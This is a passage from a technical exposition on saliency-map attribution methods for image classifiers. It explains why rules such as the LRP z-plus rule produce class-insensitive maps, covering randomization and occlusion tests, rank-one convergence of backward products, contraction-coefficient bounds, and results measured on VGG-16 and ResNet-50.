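The last objection applies to any ReLU network. Binder and colleagues argue that strongly active neurons in the last intact layer usually remain the main contributors to the output, even under random weights. Their argument compares a group $X_L$ of large activations with a group $X_S$ of small ones, where every large activation is at least $K$ times every small one. The weights are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. The argument concerns the probability that the small group's total contribution to a neuron exceeds the large group's, given that the large group's total is positive.

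Each total is a sum of normal variables, so it is itself normal with mean zero. Its variance is proportional to the sum of the squared activations in the group. The ratio of two such independent variables follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails. The small group wins when this ratio is at least 1, and inserting the factor $K$ gives the bound

$$P \le \frac12 - \frac1\pi \arctan\!\left(\frac{K}{\gamma}\right), \qquad \gamma = \sqrt{\frac{|X_S|}{|X_L|}} .$$

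(This $\gamma$ has nothing to do with the gamma rule.) For groups of equal size and $K=3$, the bound is $\tfrac12 - \arctan(3)/\pi \approx 0.10$, or about 10%. Other values follow in the same way:

| Smallest ratio of large to small activations, $K$ | Equal group sizes | Nine small activations for each large one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25% | 40% |
| 3 | 10% | 25% |
| 10 | 3% | 9% |

In the first row, the baseline, all activations are equal. One of two equal groups then exceeds the other's positive total only 25% of the time, because its own total is negative in half of all draws. A threefold difference in activation lowers this to 10%, a real effect that still leaves many exceptions. Small activations can make up for their size if they are much more numerous.

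Binder and colleagues also inserted activation statistics from three trained networks, averaged over 1,000 images, and got rather low probabilities. They then show that several methods, including gradient times input and the alpha-beta rule, never give the larger of two positive contributions to the same neuron a smaller share. Regions with strong activations should therefore tend to dominate the map both before and after randomization.

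The theorem covers a single neuron with random weights, and its extension to whole networks is based on examples. It gives reason to expect that the same broad regions will stay bright, but not that SSIM will be close to 1. It also has little bearing on the trained network, whose weights are not random draws. If training has given a weakly active feature a large weight for some class, the original map should show that feature, and randomization should remove it. Zheng and colleagues dispute the explanation more directly, with an experiment that separates large from small activations.

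### Occlusion tests rank the methods differently

These objections arose from a conflict between two kinds of test. An occlusion test covers the parts of an image that a map scores as most relevant and measures how far the network's prediction falls. Binder and colleagues replaced up to 30 of the highest-scoring regions with patches from a blurred copy of the image, using 1,000 ImageNet images on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0. Guided Backprop and several LRP variants clearly outperformed plain gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. The gradient-based methods had performed better in the randomization test.

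The two results can both be right. Covering the main object in an ImageNet photograph lowers the score for its class, so even a class-insensitive map does well on occlusion tests if it outlines that object. The occlusion results are evidence that these maps find pixels that matter to the network, but occlusion tests do not show whether the maps depend on the later layers.

Binder and colleagues acknowledge that occlusion has its own flaws, since it produces unnatural images and its results depend on how one alters them. They add that the randomization test produces an unnatural network, and that nobody deploys a well-trained model with random top layers. They accept that changing the weights should change the explanation, but they reject ranking methods by how much their maps change. In their view, the similarity score should serve only as a yes-or-no check for whether randomization has any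 effect.

Comparing two classes on an intact network avoids most of this dispute. The weights are trained, the images are natural, and the outputs for the two classes can differ freely. Pixels that the lower layers ignore will still be irrelevant to both classes, so their maps should be somewhat similar. But the other methods in the random-logit test gave clearly different maps for the two classes. Noise may explain some of that difference, but not why the z-plus maps were almost identical.

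### Changing the task

Several researchers have tried to fix the test. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attribute its flaws to the choice of images. If a picture contains a single centered digit, a random network may well respond to the digit, as a trained network does. The two networks' maps will then look similar, even with a perfect explanation method. The task is a confounder because it influences both what the network learns and which images it is given.

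They therefore built tasks where the right answer depends on only part of the picture. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they paired photographs from two groups of ImageNet classes and fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to name the object from the first group, which it did with about 77% accuracy. When an espresso appeared next to an object from the second group, plain gradients and Guided Backprop highlighted only the espresso. With a random network, both methods highlighted both objects, so Guided Backprop passed the randomization test it had failed on ordinary images.

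Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to distinguish one method from another. They did not examine the z-plus rule, and their comparison would not show whether it ignores the later layers, because the fully trained and fully random networks they use differ in every layer. A method that ignores the later layers could pass if the earlier layers had learned to suppress the second object.

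*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that results depend on how one randomizes the weights. In its image experiments, all methods that do not modify the gradient computation were sensitive to randomization.

### Changing the order and the measure

Hedström and colleagues recommend randomizing from the bottom up, or randomizing all layers at once, so that no trained features survive below the random ones. They also propose replacing pairwise similarity with a measure of complexity. One sorts the map's values into a histogram and computes its entropy $\xi$, which is low if most pixels have similar values and high if the values are spread out. The score is the relative increase in entropy from the original map $e$ to the fully randomized network's map $\hat e$:

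$$\frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)} .$$

A positive score counts as a pass, on the reasoning that a random network should give a less informative explanation.

This changed the rankings considerably. Guided Backprop moved ahead of plain gradients, and no method was best across all the networks and datasets. Pure noise usually ranked lower than it had in the original test, as it should, although in some settings the epsilon rule and Grad-CAM ranked even lower than noise. However, the histogram doesn't record where the pixels are, so if randomization merely shuffled a map's pixels, the score would be zero even though the explanation had changed completely.

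Hedström and colleagues also scored the tests for reliability, from 0 to 1, based on whether their results stay stable under small disturbances and change under large ones. For a set of methods that included the z-plus rule, on VGG-16 with ImageNet, the entropy version scored 0.651, the noise-averaged version 0.649 and the original 0.650. The entropy version did better with a small network on handwritten digits, at 0.740 against 0.600.

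The maps from all ten methods changed to some degree, so Hedström and colleagues conclude that all of the methods, including the z-plus rule, pass the yes-or-no check. This is compatible with the failure that Sixt and colleagues reported, because new weights in the first layer change $M_1$, which can change the map even if the backward product is exactly rank one. Randomizing from the bottom addresses the complaint about surviving features, but it no longer isolates the later layers, where the z-plus rule has its problem. The top-down order is still more informative about those layers. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) runs the top-down, bottom-up and single-layer versions side by side, which keeps both kinds of information.

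The choice of similarity measure remains unsettled. *Playing the network backward* omits SSIM because of objections by Binder and colleagues, and instead reports HOG similarity and the rank correlation of absolute values. But Binder and colleagues' proof about noise also covers rank correlation, and they advise against discarding the sign.

Similarity measures can give very different results for the same maps. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), the maps from the paper's own method had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the originals after full randomization, which, alone, would suggest that the method is insensitive to the weights. But their rank correlation was −0.163, and the top 10% of locations overlapped by 0.109, about what one would expect by chance. Smooth maps can have a high cosine similarity even if their peaks are in different places.

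It is also hard to say how much similarity is too much. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains weather-forecasting networks, adds a baseline. It randomizes all the weights with five random seeds, then compares the trained network's maps with the random ones and the random ones with each other. The second comparison measures how much similarity comes from the input and the architecture alone. A top-down version could keep the lower layers fixed and draw several sets of random upper layers. Under the z-plus rule, both comparisons should give similarities close to 1, and a control method on the same network would show whether the shared lower layers are enough to produce that result.

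## Why the backward product approaches a rank-one matrix

A matrix has rank one if all its columns are multiples of a single vector. Such a matrix has the form $C = c\,\gamma^\top$, where column $k$ is the vector $c$ times the number $\gamma_k$. Multiplying it by a seed gives

$$C s = (\gamma^\top s)\, c .$$

The term in brackets is one number, so the seed controls the strength and sign of the map but has no influence on its pattern, $c$. If the columns of $C$ also sum to one, we can scale $c$ to sum to one as well. Every $\gamma_k$ is then 1, and the number in brackets is the total of the seed. (A zero-sum seed would give an empty map, which matters for the contrastive methods.)

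The backward product of a real network is only approximately rank-one. How close it comes depends on the number of layers and how thoroughly each layer mixes the relevance it receives.

### The theorem and the shrinking cone

Sixt and colleagues prove a theorem about an endless sequence of matrices $A_1, A_2, A_3, \dots$, which stand for the layers from the input upward. Its conditions are:

- All entries are non-negative.
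- No matrix has a column of zeros.
- The matrices fit together for multiplication, and their sizes stay below some fixed bound.
- The sequence has a limit. If the matrices come in several shapes, those of each shape must converge entry by entry.
- The limit has no column of zeros and no two orthogonal columns.

The product then converges to a rank-one matrix:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{\infty} A_i = \bar c\,\gamma^\top .$$

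The condition on orthogonal columns matters most. Two non-negative columns are orthogonal only if no row has a positive entry in both, which means the two neurons pass relevance to entirely separate sets of inputs.

The columns of $A_1$ are non-negative vectors that span a cone. Each column of $A_1A_2$ is a sum of columns of $A_1$ with non-negative weights, so it lies inside that cone. Likewise, the columns of $A_1A_2A_3$ lie inside the cone spanned by the columns of $A_1A_2$. Each new layer gives a cone inside the previous one, and if the layers mix enough, the cones narrow to a single ray. Negative entries would break the argument, because a sum with negative weights can point outside the cone.

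The proof turns this picture into a statement about angles:

1. Let $M_n = A_1 \cdots A_n$, and let $s_n$ be the cosine of the largest angle between any two columns of $M_n$. The aim is to show that $s_n$ approaches 1.
2. The new columns are non-negative combinations of the old ones, so the largest angle can't grow. The sequence $s_n$ therefore never decreases, and since a cosine is at most 1, it must converge.
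3. Suppose that it converges to something below 1. Either some pair of columns keeps returning to an angle clearly smaller than the largest one, or the angles between all pairs approach the same non-zero value.
4. If some pair stays closer together, combinations that use that pair have a larger cosine than the worst case in step 2 allows for. If all the angles are equal, the columns partly cancel sideways when added, so their sum is shorter than the sum of their lengths, and this also raises the cosine. In both situations $s_n$ grows again and again by a factor greater than 1, and would eventually exceed 1, which is impossible.
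5. The only escape is that certain products of entries in the limit matrix are zero. Solving the resulting equations leaves matrices that already have rank one, have a column of zeros, or have two orthogonal columns.

The last lines of the proof also exclude limits in which a column is a multiple of a standard basis vector, which would mean that a neuron sends all its relevance to one input. The theorem's statement omits this exclusion.

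Mathematicians knew results of this kind before anyone applied them to attribution maps. Sixt and colleagues credit Hajnal's *On Products of Non-Negative Matrices* (1976) and Friedland's *Convergence of products of matrices in projective spaces* (2006) with similar results for square matrices. They point out that Friedland's theorem extends to layers of different widths if one multiplies neighboring matrices until each group forms a square matrix. According to *Contractive inhomogeneous products of non-negative matrices* (1979), Hajnal's result holds under wide conditions and does not require the factors to be equal.

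### Why conservation matters

The proof has a gap, though it doesn't matter for rules that conserve relevance. In step 2, Sixt and colleagues set the length of every column of $M_n$ to one, because the angle between two columns doesn't depend on their lengths. But the direction of a sum of columns does. If some columns grow much faster than others, they dominate every sum they enter, and the growth guaranteed in steps 3 to 5 can shrink toward zero.

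If every layer has the same matrix, with columns $(1,1,0)$, $(1,1,0)$ and $(1,1,3)$, all the conditions hold, including the extra exclusion at the end of the proof. After $n$ layers the first column is $2^{n-1}(1,1,0)$, while the third is $(3^n-2^n,\ 3^n-2^n,\ 3^n)$, which approaches the direction $(1,1,1)$. Relevance seeded on the first neuron therefore never reaches the third pixel, while relevance seeded on the third neuron spreads equally over all three pixels in the limit. The whole product divided by $3^n$ does approach a rank-one matrix, but only because its first two columns shrink to zero. If each column is rescaled separately, the user would still see two different patterns.

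Olivier and Thomas (2009) describe this behavior in general in *Projective convergence of columns for inhomogeneous products of matrices with nonnegative entries*. Under their conditions, the columns of a long product can fall into several groups. Each group approaches its own direction, and the columns of one group become negligible compared with those of the next.

If the propagation rule conserves relevance, no column of $M_n$ can outgrow the others without limit. Every column then sums to one, so with $m$ pixels its Euclidean length lies between $1/\sqrt m$ and 1. The matrix in the example has column sums of 2, 2 and 5, so no conserving rule could produce it.

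The theorem also gives no rate of convergence, which matters for a network with 16 layers. *Almost Sure Convergence of Products of 2 × 2 Nonnegative Matrices* (2013) gives an example where the columns approach each other only at the rate $1/n$. A simple version uses the columns $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ at every layer. After $n$ layers the columns of the product are $(1,0)$ and $(n,1)$, so after 16 layers they are still almost 4 degrees apart. For rules that conserve relevance, a different argument gives a bound at any depth.

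### A bound for a finite number of layers

Suppose that the entries of a propagation matrix $M$ are non-negative and each column sums to one. The contraction coefficient of $M$ is half the largest L1 distance between two of its columns:

$$\tau(M) = \frac12 \max_{k,k'} \sum_j \left| M_{jk} - M_{jk'} \right| .$$

Two columns that sum to one can differ by at most 2 in L1 distance, so the factor of one half keeps $\tau$ between 0 and 1. An equivalent formula is

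$$\tau(M) = 1 - \min_{k,k'} \sum_j \min(M_{jk}, M_{jk'}) ,$$

where the sum is the overlap between two columns, the share of relevance that both neurons send to the same inputs. The coefficient is 0 if all columns are equal, so that the matrix already has rank one. It is 1 if some pair of neurons has no overlap at all. (Neurons with zero activation never receive relevance under the z-plus rule, so one can leave out their columns.)

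The coefficient comes from the theory of Markov chains, where such matrices hold the probabilities of moving between states. Seneta (2006), in *Markov and the Creation of Markov Chains*, traces it to a 1906 paper by Markov. Later authors usually named it after Dobrushin, who used it in 1956, and Seneta proposes calling it the Markov–Dobrushin coefficient. Ipsen and Selee (2011) survey its properties in *Ergodicity Coefficients Defined by Vector Norms*. Both works compare rows because the rows of their matrices sum to one, whereas *Partial norms and the convergence of general products of matrices* uses columns, as here. *Linear Bounds between Contraction Coefficients for f-Divergences* (2015) notes that the coefficient is below 1 exactly when no two rows are orthogonal. With rows and columns swapped, this is the main condition of Sixt and colleagues' theorem.

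To see what the coefficient does, take two relevance vectors with the same total, and let $z$ be their difference. The positive entries of $z$ add up to some amount $t$ and the negative entries to $-t$, so $\lVert z\rVert_1 = 2t$. The matrix turns the positive part into $t$ times a weighted average of its columns, and the negative part into $-t$ times another weighted average. Two such averages can't be further apart than the two most distant columns, whose distance is $2\tau(M)$. Therefore

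$$\lVert Mz \rVert_1 \le 2t\,\tau(M) = \tau(M)\,\lVert z\rVert_1 .$$

Since the columns of $M$ sum to one, the entries of $Mz$ still sum to zero, and the next layer down shrinks the difference again. The factors multiply:

$$\lVert M_1 M_2 \cdots M_n z\rVert_1 \le \tau(M_1)\,\tau(M_2)\cdots\tau(M_n)\,\lVert z\rVert_1 .$$

Now let $P_c$ be the map for class $c$ divided by its logit, so that its entries sum to one. The seeds behind $P_c$ and $P_{c'}$ each have a single entry of 1, in different places, and their L1 distance is 2. This gives the bound on how much the maps of two classes can differ:

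$$\frac12 \lVert P_c - P_{c'}\rVert_1 \le \tau(M_1)\,\tau(M_2)\cdots\tau(M_n) .$$

The left side is the share of relevance that would have to move to turn one map into the other. If every layer had a coefficient of 0.5, ten layers would limit this share to about 0.1%. The layers can have different widths, because the derivation uses only the signs of the entries and the column sums. In their 2025 analysis of averaged maps, Binder and colleagues also write LRP as a product of possibly non-square matrices whose columns sum to one, but they allow negative entries.

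The bound doesn't require the matrices to approach a limit. Since $\tau \le e^{-(1-\tau)}$ for every number, the product of the coefficients is at most

$$\exp\!\Big(-\sum_{l=1}^{n} \big(1-\tau(M_l)\big)\Big) .$$

If the sum of each layer's smallest column overlap grows without limit, the maps must become identical. Seneta gives this condition for square matrices. He also shows that if one keeps adding factors on the side that corresponds to the top of a network, the columns all converge to the same fixed vector, because each new column is a weighted average of the previous ones and the range they cover can only narrow.

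The random walker of Excitation Backprop gives another explanation. Suppose that every neuron in a layer sends at least a fraction $g$ of its relevance out in one common pattern. At each step, the walker then has a chance of $g$ of choosing its next neuron from that pattern, regardless of its current position. Once it does, its starting class no longer affects where it goes. The chance that this never happens in $n$ layers is $(1-g)^n$. *Soft Separation for Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2026) states that, under the corresponding condition for Markov chains, the coefficient is at most $1-g$. *Diffusion of Context and Credit Information in Markovian Models* uses the same coefficient to measure how quickly a Markov chain loses information about its initial state, which here is the class.

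### Two neurons per layer

Consider a network with two classes, two neurons in every layer and two pixels, in which every layer has the propagation matrix

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix} .$$

The columns differ by 0.3 in each entry, so their L1 distance is 0.6 and the contraction coefficient is 0.3. With one layer, the map for class A is the first column and the map for class B is the second. Further layers give these maps:

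| Layers | Map for class A | Map for class B | Difference per entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.3 |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.09 |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) | 0.027 |
| 6 | (0.5717, 0.4283) | (0.5710, 0.4290) | 0.0007 |

With one layer, the first pixel is more relevant for class A and the second for class B. With two layers, the first pixel is more relevant for both classes. After six layers, the two maps differ by less than a fifth of one step on a 256-level gray scale. Both maps approach $(4/7, 3/7)$, the vector that $M$ leaves unchanged.

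The difference in this example is exactly $0.3^n$, so the bound is as tight as it can be. With more than two neurons the true difference is often much smaller than the bound.

### One cause for both failures

The class affects the relevance maps only through the seed, so when the product of contraction coefficients is small, the maps for any two classes are nearly proportional.

The top-down randomization test likewise changes only the relevance vector that enters the intact layers, from layer $k$ downward. After dividing by the totals, the distance between the old and new vectors is at most 2, however drastic the change above. The old map $P$ and the new map $\tilde P$ therefore satisfy

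$$\frac12\lVert P - \tilde P\rVert_1 \le \tau(M_1)\,\tau(M_2)\cdots\tau(M_k) .$$

In the six-layer example, suppose we replace the top three layers with any others that follow the z-plus rule. The product of the lower three layers has columns (0.583, 0.417) and (0.556, 0.444), and the new map is a weighted average of the two, so the first pixel's share must lie between 0.556 and 0.583. It was about 0.571 before the change, so it can move by at most 0.016.

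The bound becomes weaker as randomization moves down, because fewer intact layers remain. Once randomization reaches the first layer, nothing is left of the original product, and the whole pattern can change. The theory thus predicts that the maps in the test will stay nearly constant for a long period, then change when randomization nears the bottom.

Z-plus maps still vary from one image to the next because the common pattern depends on the activations, which change in every layer when the image changes. Every map is a weighted average of the columns of $M_1$, and each column shows how one first-layer neuron distributes its relevance over the pixels. First-layer neurons in image classifiers typically respond to edges and colors, so the maps can follow the outlines of objects even though the choice of class hardly affects them.

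### Layers that mix only some of the relevance

The theorem and the bound both depend on overlapping columns, but some common layers have columns that don't overlap. The simplest is an identity matrix, which sends each neuron's relevance to a different input. Its coefficient is 1, and any product of identity matrices is still the identity. Permutation matrices, which only reorder the neurons, behave the same way, as Ipsen and Selee note. So does max-pooling with separate windows, because each pooled neuron sends all its relevance to a different input.

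A few such layers do not prevent convergence. With a coefficient of 1, they don't bring two maps closer together, but no layer under the z-plus rule can move them further apart, so the similarity that the other layers produced remains.

**1×1 convolutions.** A 1×1 convolution combines the channels at each location of a feature map but never combines different locations. Its propagation matrix consists of separate blocks, one per location, and the blocks never mix when one multiplies such matrices. Sixt and colleagues conclude that convergence then happens only within each location. In a stack of these layers, the relevance at the bottom approaches

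$$R \approx \sum_p t_p\, c_p ,$$

where $t_p$ is the total relevance that arrives at location $p$ from above and $c_p$ is a fixed pattern over the channels at that location. The class can still decide how much relevance each location receives, but it can't decide how the location distributes it. With 49 locations, the product would approach rank 49 instead of rank one.

The location totals set by a signed rule in the top layers can persist through the positive-only layers below, which helps explain the good grid localization that Rao and colleagues obtained with such a rule.

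The overlapping kernels of a 3×3 convolution pass relevance to neighboring locations, so relevance spreads across the image, but slowly. Two neurons at distant locations share no inputs, so the coefficient of a single layer is 1. This makes the layer-by-layer bound useless, and one has to apply the coefficient to the product of several layers instead.

After $L$ such layers, relevance can move up to $L$ positions in each direction, so two neurons $d$ positions apart can share an input only if $2L \ge d$. Opposite corners of a 7×7 feature map are 6 positions apart along each axis, so three layers are enough for them to share an input. On a map 56 positions wide, opposite corners would need 28 layers without pooling.

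Mixing is also still poor when the first overlap occurs. If a kernel divides relevance equally among its positions, the random walker moves by −1, 0 or 1 along each axis with equal probability. This step has variance 2/3, so after $L$ layers the walker has typically moved only about $\sqrt{2L/3}$ positions along each axis, or 2 positions after six layers. The channels at one location can mix much faster, because each can draw on every channel below it. The fine detail of a map should therefore become fixed first, while its coarse distribution over the image stays adjustable for longer. Sixt and colleagues also find that overlapping kernels converge globally, but more slowly than dense layers.

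*Contractive inhomogeneous products of non-negative matrices* takes a similar approach to sparse factors. One of its main conditions is that, for some fixed $g$, any product of $g$ factors from the set has no zero entries, though the individual factors can have many. Under this and its other conditions, the difference in direction between two positive vectors decays at least exponentially.

Distance does not limit mixing in dense layers, because every neuron can send relevance to every location. VGG-16 has three dense layers at the top. If the z-plus rule is applied there too, relevance from different classes can already have a similar distribution before it reaches the convolutional layers, and the slow spatial mixing in those layers then matters little.

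**Global average pooling.** ResNet-50 has only one dense layer. Below it, a pooling layer averages each channel over the 7×7 locations of the last feature map. Sixt and colleagues point out that the backward pass through this layer gives every location the same gradient vector. Relevance propagation then distributes each channel's relevance across the locations in proportion to the channel's activation at each one.

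Pooling alone does not make the columns more alike, because different channels have separate inputs. If one channel is active only on the left of the image and another only on the right, a class that relies on the first will still get a map concentrated on the left. But after pooling, a class can select locations only by weighting whole channels, so classes whose positive weights cover many of the same channels start with similar totals at each location. The 3×3 convolutions on the small 7×7 map then mix these totals further, which is why Sixt and colleagues find considerable global convergence in ResNet-50.

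**Skip connections.** In a residual block, a share of each neuron's relevance goes straight to the same neuron in the layer below. Suppose that this share is at most $d$, and that the rest passes through a block with coefficient $\tau$. The overlap between two columns is then at least $(1-d)(1-\tau)$, and the coefficient of the whole block is at most

$$1-(1-d)(1-\tau) = d + (1-d)\,\tau .$$

This is below 1 whenever $d$ and $\tau$ both are, so skip connections slow convergence but don't stop it. If half of the relevance in the two-neuron example skips each layer, the columns become (0.85, 0.15) and (0.2, 0.8), and the coefficient rises from 0.3 to 0.65. It then takes 17 layers to make the maps as similar as six layers did without skip connections. If $d$ is 1 for two neurons, the block passes their relevance down unchanged, and the bound no longer guarantees convergence.

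A positive bias can absorb part of a neuron's relevance, so that its column sums to less than one. The argument still works if, starting at the first layer, one divides each column by its sum and multiplies the matching row of the next layer's matrix by that sum. The rescaled matrices have columns that sum to one, and the columns of their product have the same directions as before. The coefficients may change, because the rescaling gives more weight to neurons whose relevance reaches the pixels. A column of zeros is still a problem because it has no direction to compare.

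### Simulated chains

Sixt and colleagues used chains of random matrices to simulate how fast the product converges. They gave the matrices the shapes of the layers in VGG-16 and multiplied them from the last layer downward, as in the backward pass. They treated each convolution as 1×1, so a 3×3 kernel connecting 256 and 128 channels became a 256 by 128 matrix. At each step they computed the median cosine similarity between the columns of the product.

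They made non-negative matrices by drawing entries from a normal distribution and setting the negative ones to zero, which leaves about half of the entries at zero. For strictly positive matrices, they took absolute values instead. They also tested stochastic matrices. For all three kinds, the distance of the cosine from 1 fell along a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which indicates exponential convergence. The zeros made the line only slightly less steep. After seven steps the columns had converged to a single direction, up to floating-point precision. (The researchers also tried chains with negative entries, which bear on the alpha-beta rule.)

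This convergence is much faster than the contraction bound guarantees. In a very wide dense layer with many active inputs and independent, normally distributed weights, the overlap between two columns under the z-plus rule is about $1 - 1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.29$, so the contraction coefficient is about 0.71. Seven such layers give a bound of $0.71^7 \approx 0.09$, which would still allow a visible difference between two maps.

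The bound is so loose because it assumes the worst possible difference in every layer, one concentrated on the two neurons with the least overlap. A difference between two classes starts out like that, but after one layer it is spread over many neurons in small positive and negative amounts. In the next layer, each input receives a randomly weighted sum of these amounts, which mostly cancel. For the half-zero matrices, a rough calculation shows that each layer multiplies the relative size of the difference by about $1.5/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of neurons over which the difference is spread.

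With 512 neurons this factor is about 0.065. The distance of the cosine from 1 scales with the square of the difference, so it shrinks about 240-fold per layer. After six or seven layers it is close to the limit of double precision, which agrees with the simulation. Wider layers should converge faster.

The simulation has limits as a model of an image classifier. It treats every kernel as 1×1, which leaves out the slow mixing between locations, so the result describes dense layers or the channels at a single location. Even with a median close to 1, a minority of columns could remain different. The cancellation also depends on the weights being independent. If training has produced groups of neurons that take most of their inputs from their own group, differences between the groups will persist through more layers than in a random chain.

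## Which rules converge in trained networks

Random matrices give only an indication of how a real network behaves, so Sixt and colleagues measured rank-one convergence directly in three trained networks. They used a measure they call cosine similarity convergence (CSC).

### Measuring convergence with random relevance

The measurement starts the backward pass from random numbers instead of a class score. For one image and one propagation rule, it works like this:

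1. Choose a starting layer, for example the last one, and draw two relevance vectors for it, with every entry from a standard normal distribution.
2. Propagate both vectors backward with the same rule.
3. At each layer on the way down, compute the cosine of the angle between the two results $r$ and $r'$:

$$\cos(r, r') = \frac{r^\top r'}{\lVert r\rVert\,\lVert r'\rVert} .$$

Two random high-dimensional vectors are almost at right angles, so the cosine starts near 0. If the backward product has rank one, both vectors become multiples of the same pattern, and the cosine is 1, or −1 if the multiples have opposite signs, which random starting vectors allow. Only the alignment matters here, so the sign should be ignored. Sixt and colleagues used 200 ImageNet images with five random vectors each, which gave 1,000 paths through the network, and plotted the median cosine at every layer.

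In a convolutional layer, each location of the feature map has its own cosine, so a layer of 14 by 14 locations gives 196 values. A cosine near 1 means that the relevance at that location is split among the channels in fixed proportions, but the class might still control how much relevance each location receives, which this cosine doesn't measure. Testing that requires comparing whole maps, as in the random-logit test. The cosine jumps at the input because each pixel has only three color channels, so the first convolutional layer is the lowest one with an informative value.

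CSC needs only two backward passes per comparison. Another way to measure convergence is to compute the backward product and compare its two largest singular values, since a rank-one matrix has only one nonzero singular value. Sixt and colleagues consider this well motivated but too computationally demanding. The first convolutional layer of VGG-16 has about 3.2 million outputs, so a matrix from 1,000 logits down to that layer has more than three billion entries, and each image requires a separate matrix.

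### Results on three networks

The three networks were VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small CIFAR-10 network with four convolutional and two dense layers. Every method with a modified backward pass, except the z rule and DeepLIFT, reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, though alpha-5 beta-4 converged less strongly on VGG-16.

| Method | Convergence |
| --- | --- |
| z-plus rule | Among the fastest |
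| PatternNet | Among the fastest |
| DeepLIFT with its two streams separated | Among the fastest |
| PatternAttribution | Slower, but still exponential |
| alpha-2 beta-1 | Converges |
| alpha-5 beta-4 | Considerable on ResNet-50, weaker on VGG-16 |
| Guided Backprop and two related methods | Converge |
| z rule | None |
| DeepLIFT | None |

A cosine of 0.99 is a fairly generous threshold. Two vectors of equal length with that cosine are 8 degrees apart and differ by 14% of their length, which could be visible in a map. The z-plus rule far exceeded this threshold on the six-layer network, where its median cosine was above 0.999999, leaving a difference of about 0.1%. The failure therefore does not require a deep network. The small network's upper dense layer has 1,024 inputs, and the one below it has 8,192, which is wide enough to mix relevance thoroughly in very few steps.

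The theorem doesn't explain why random vectors align under Guided Backprop and its relatives. These methods apply a ReLU to the relevance itself, so their backward pass isn't linear and has no single matrix that could have rank one. The separated version of DeepLIFT gave a cosine of 0 in the first layers of ResNet-50, which Sixt and colleagues attribute to numerical instability.

### What negative relevance changes

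The columns of a propagation matrix also sum to one under the z rule and the alpha-beta rule, so conservation can't explain why relevance converges. The contraction bound holds for matrices with negative entries too, but its coefficient, half the largest L1 distance between two columns, can then exceed 1.

Suppose that a layer has two neurons and two inputs, and that each input excites one neuron and inhibits the other. The alpha-2 beta-1 rule gives

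$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} .$$

Both columns sum to one, but their L1 distance is 6, so the coefficient is 3. If every layer has this matrix, the maps for the two classes move apart:

| Layers | Map for class A | Map for class B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (2, −1) | (−1, 2) |
| 2 | (5, −4) | (−4, 5) |
| 3 | (14, −13) | (−13, 14) |

The z-plus rule would give (1, 0) and (0, 1) at every depth. The two neurons share no positive inputs, so the rule wouldn't merge the maps here, but it could never push them further apart.

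The example also shows a drawback of signed relevance. Each map still sums to 1, but after three layers that sum is 14 units of positive relevance minus 13 of negative relevance. Binder and colleagues, in their 2025 analysis of averaged maps, prove that the positive relevance after $t$ layers is at most $2^{t-1}(1+\beta)^t$ for a seed with non-negative entries that sum to one. For $\beta = 1$, this limit is 2, 8 and 32 after one, two and three layers. Since each layer can multiply the summed absolute relevance by at most $\alpha+\beta = 3$, a tighter limit is $(3^t+1)/2$, which the example reaches exactly. After 16 layers, the tighter limit is about 21 million units of positive relevance, with almost as much negative relevance. Real networks stay far below this, but the limit for z-plus is 1 at any depth.

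To see why the theorem doesn't cover this rule, write the relevance as a difference $R = P - Q$, where $P$ and $Q$ are both non-negative. One layer of the alpha-beta rule then does the following:

$$P' = \alpha M^+ P + \beta M^- Q, \qquad Q' = \alpha M^+ Q + \beta M^- P .$$

Relevance changes streams whenever it passes through a negative contribution. These two equations contain no negative numbers, so the argument about shrinking cones applies to the two streams together, and if the layers mix well, $P$ and $Q$ approach the same pattern. But the map is $P - Q$, so the shared pattern cancels, and the theorem doesn't describe what remains. *Playing the network backward* proves that alpha-beta maps in ReLU networks have this form. It models the backward pass as a game in which the turn passes to the opponent at each negative weight. The map is then the logit times the difference between the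 two players' weighted visits to each pixel.

### Why alpha-2 beta-1 converges anyway

Negative entries make divergence possible, but in a wide layer they usually aren't strong enough to cause it. Suppose that the weights are independent and normally distributed and all activations are equal. A calculation like the one for z-plus then shows that each layer multiplies the relative difference between two relevance vectors by about

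$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi(\alpha^2+\beta^2) - 1}{N}} ,$$

where $N$ is the number of neurons over which the difference is spread. As before, the positive and negative parts of the difference mostly cancel. Raising alpha and beta makes these parts larger, but it leaves the relevance that the two vectors share as it was, because $\alpha - \beta$ is still 1.

| Neurons, $N$ | z-plus | alpha-2 beta-1 | alpha-5 beta-4 |
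| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 1.41 |
| 128 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 512 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.50 |

The convolutional layers of VGG-16 have between 64 and 512 channels. Alpha-2 beta-1 shrinks differences at all of these widths, but more slowly than z-plus. Alpha-5 beta-4 shrinks them in the wide upper layers, leaves them unchanged at 128 channels and enlarges them at 64. The layers between the blocks of ResNet-50 have 256 to 2,048 channels, so convergence should be stronger there. The estimate is rough, because many neurons in a trained network are inactive and the weights aren't independent, but it agrees with the measurements.

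It also agrees with a simulation by Sixt and colleagues, who varied the strength of negative entries in chains of random matrices shaped like VGG-16's layers. The chains still converged for beta below about 4, which is why they included alpha-5 beta-4 in the tests on trained networks.

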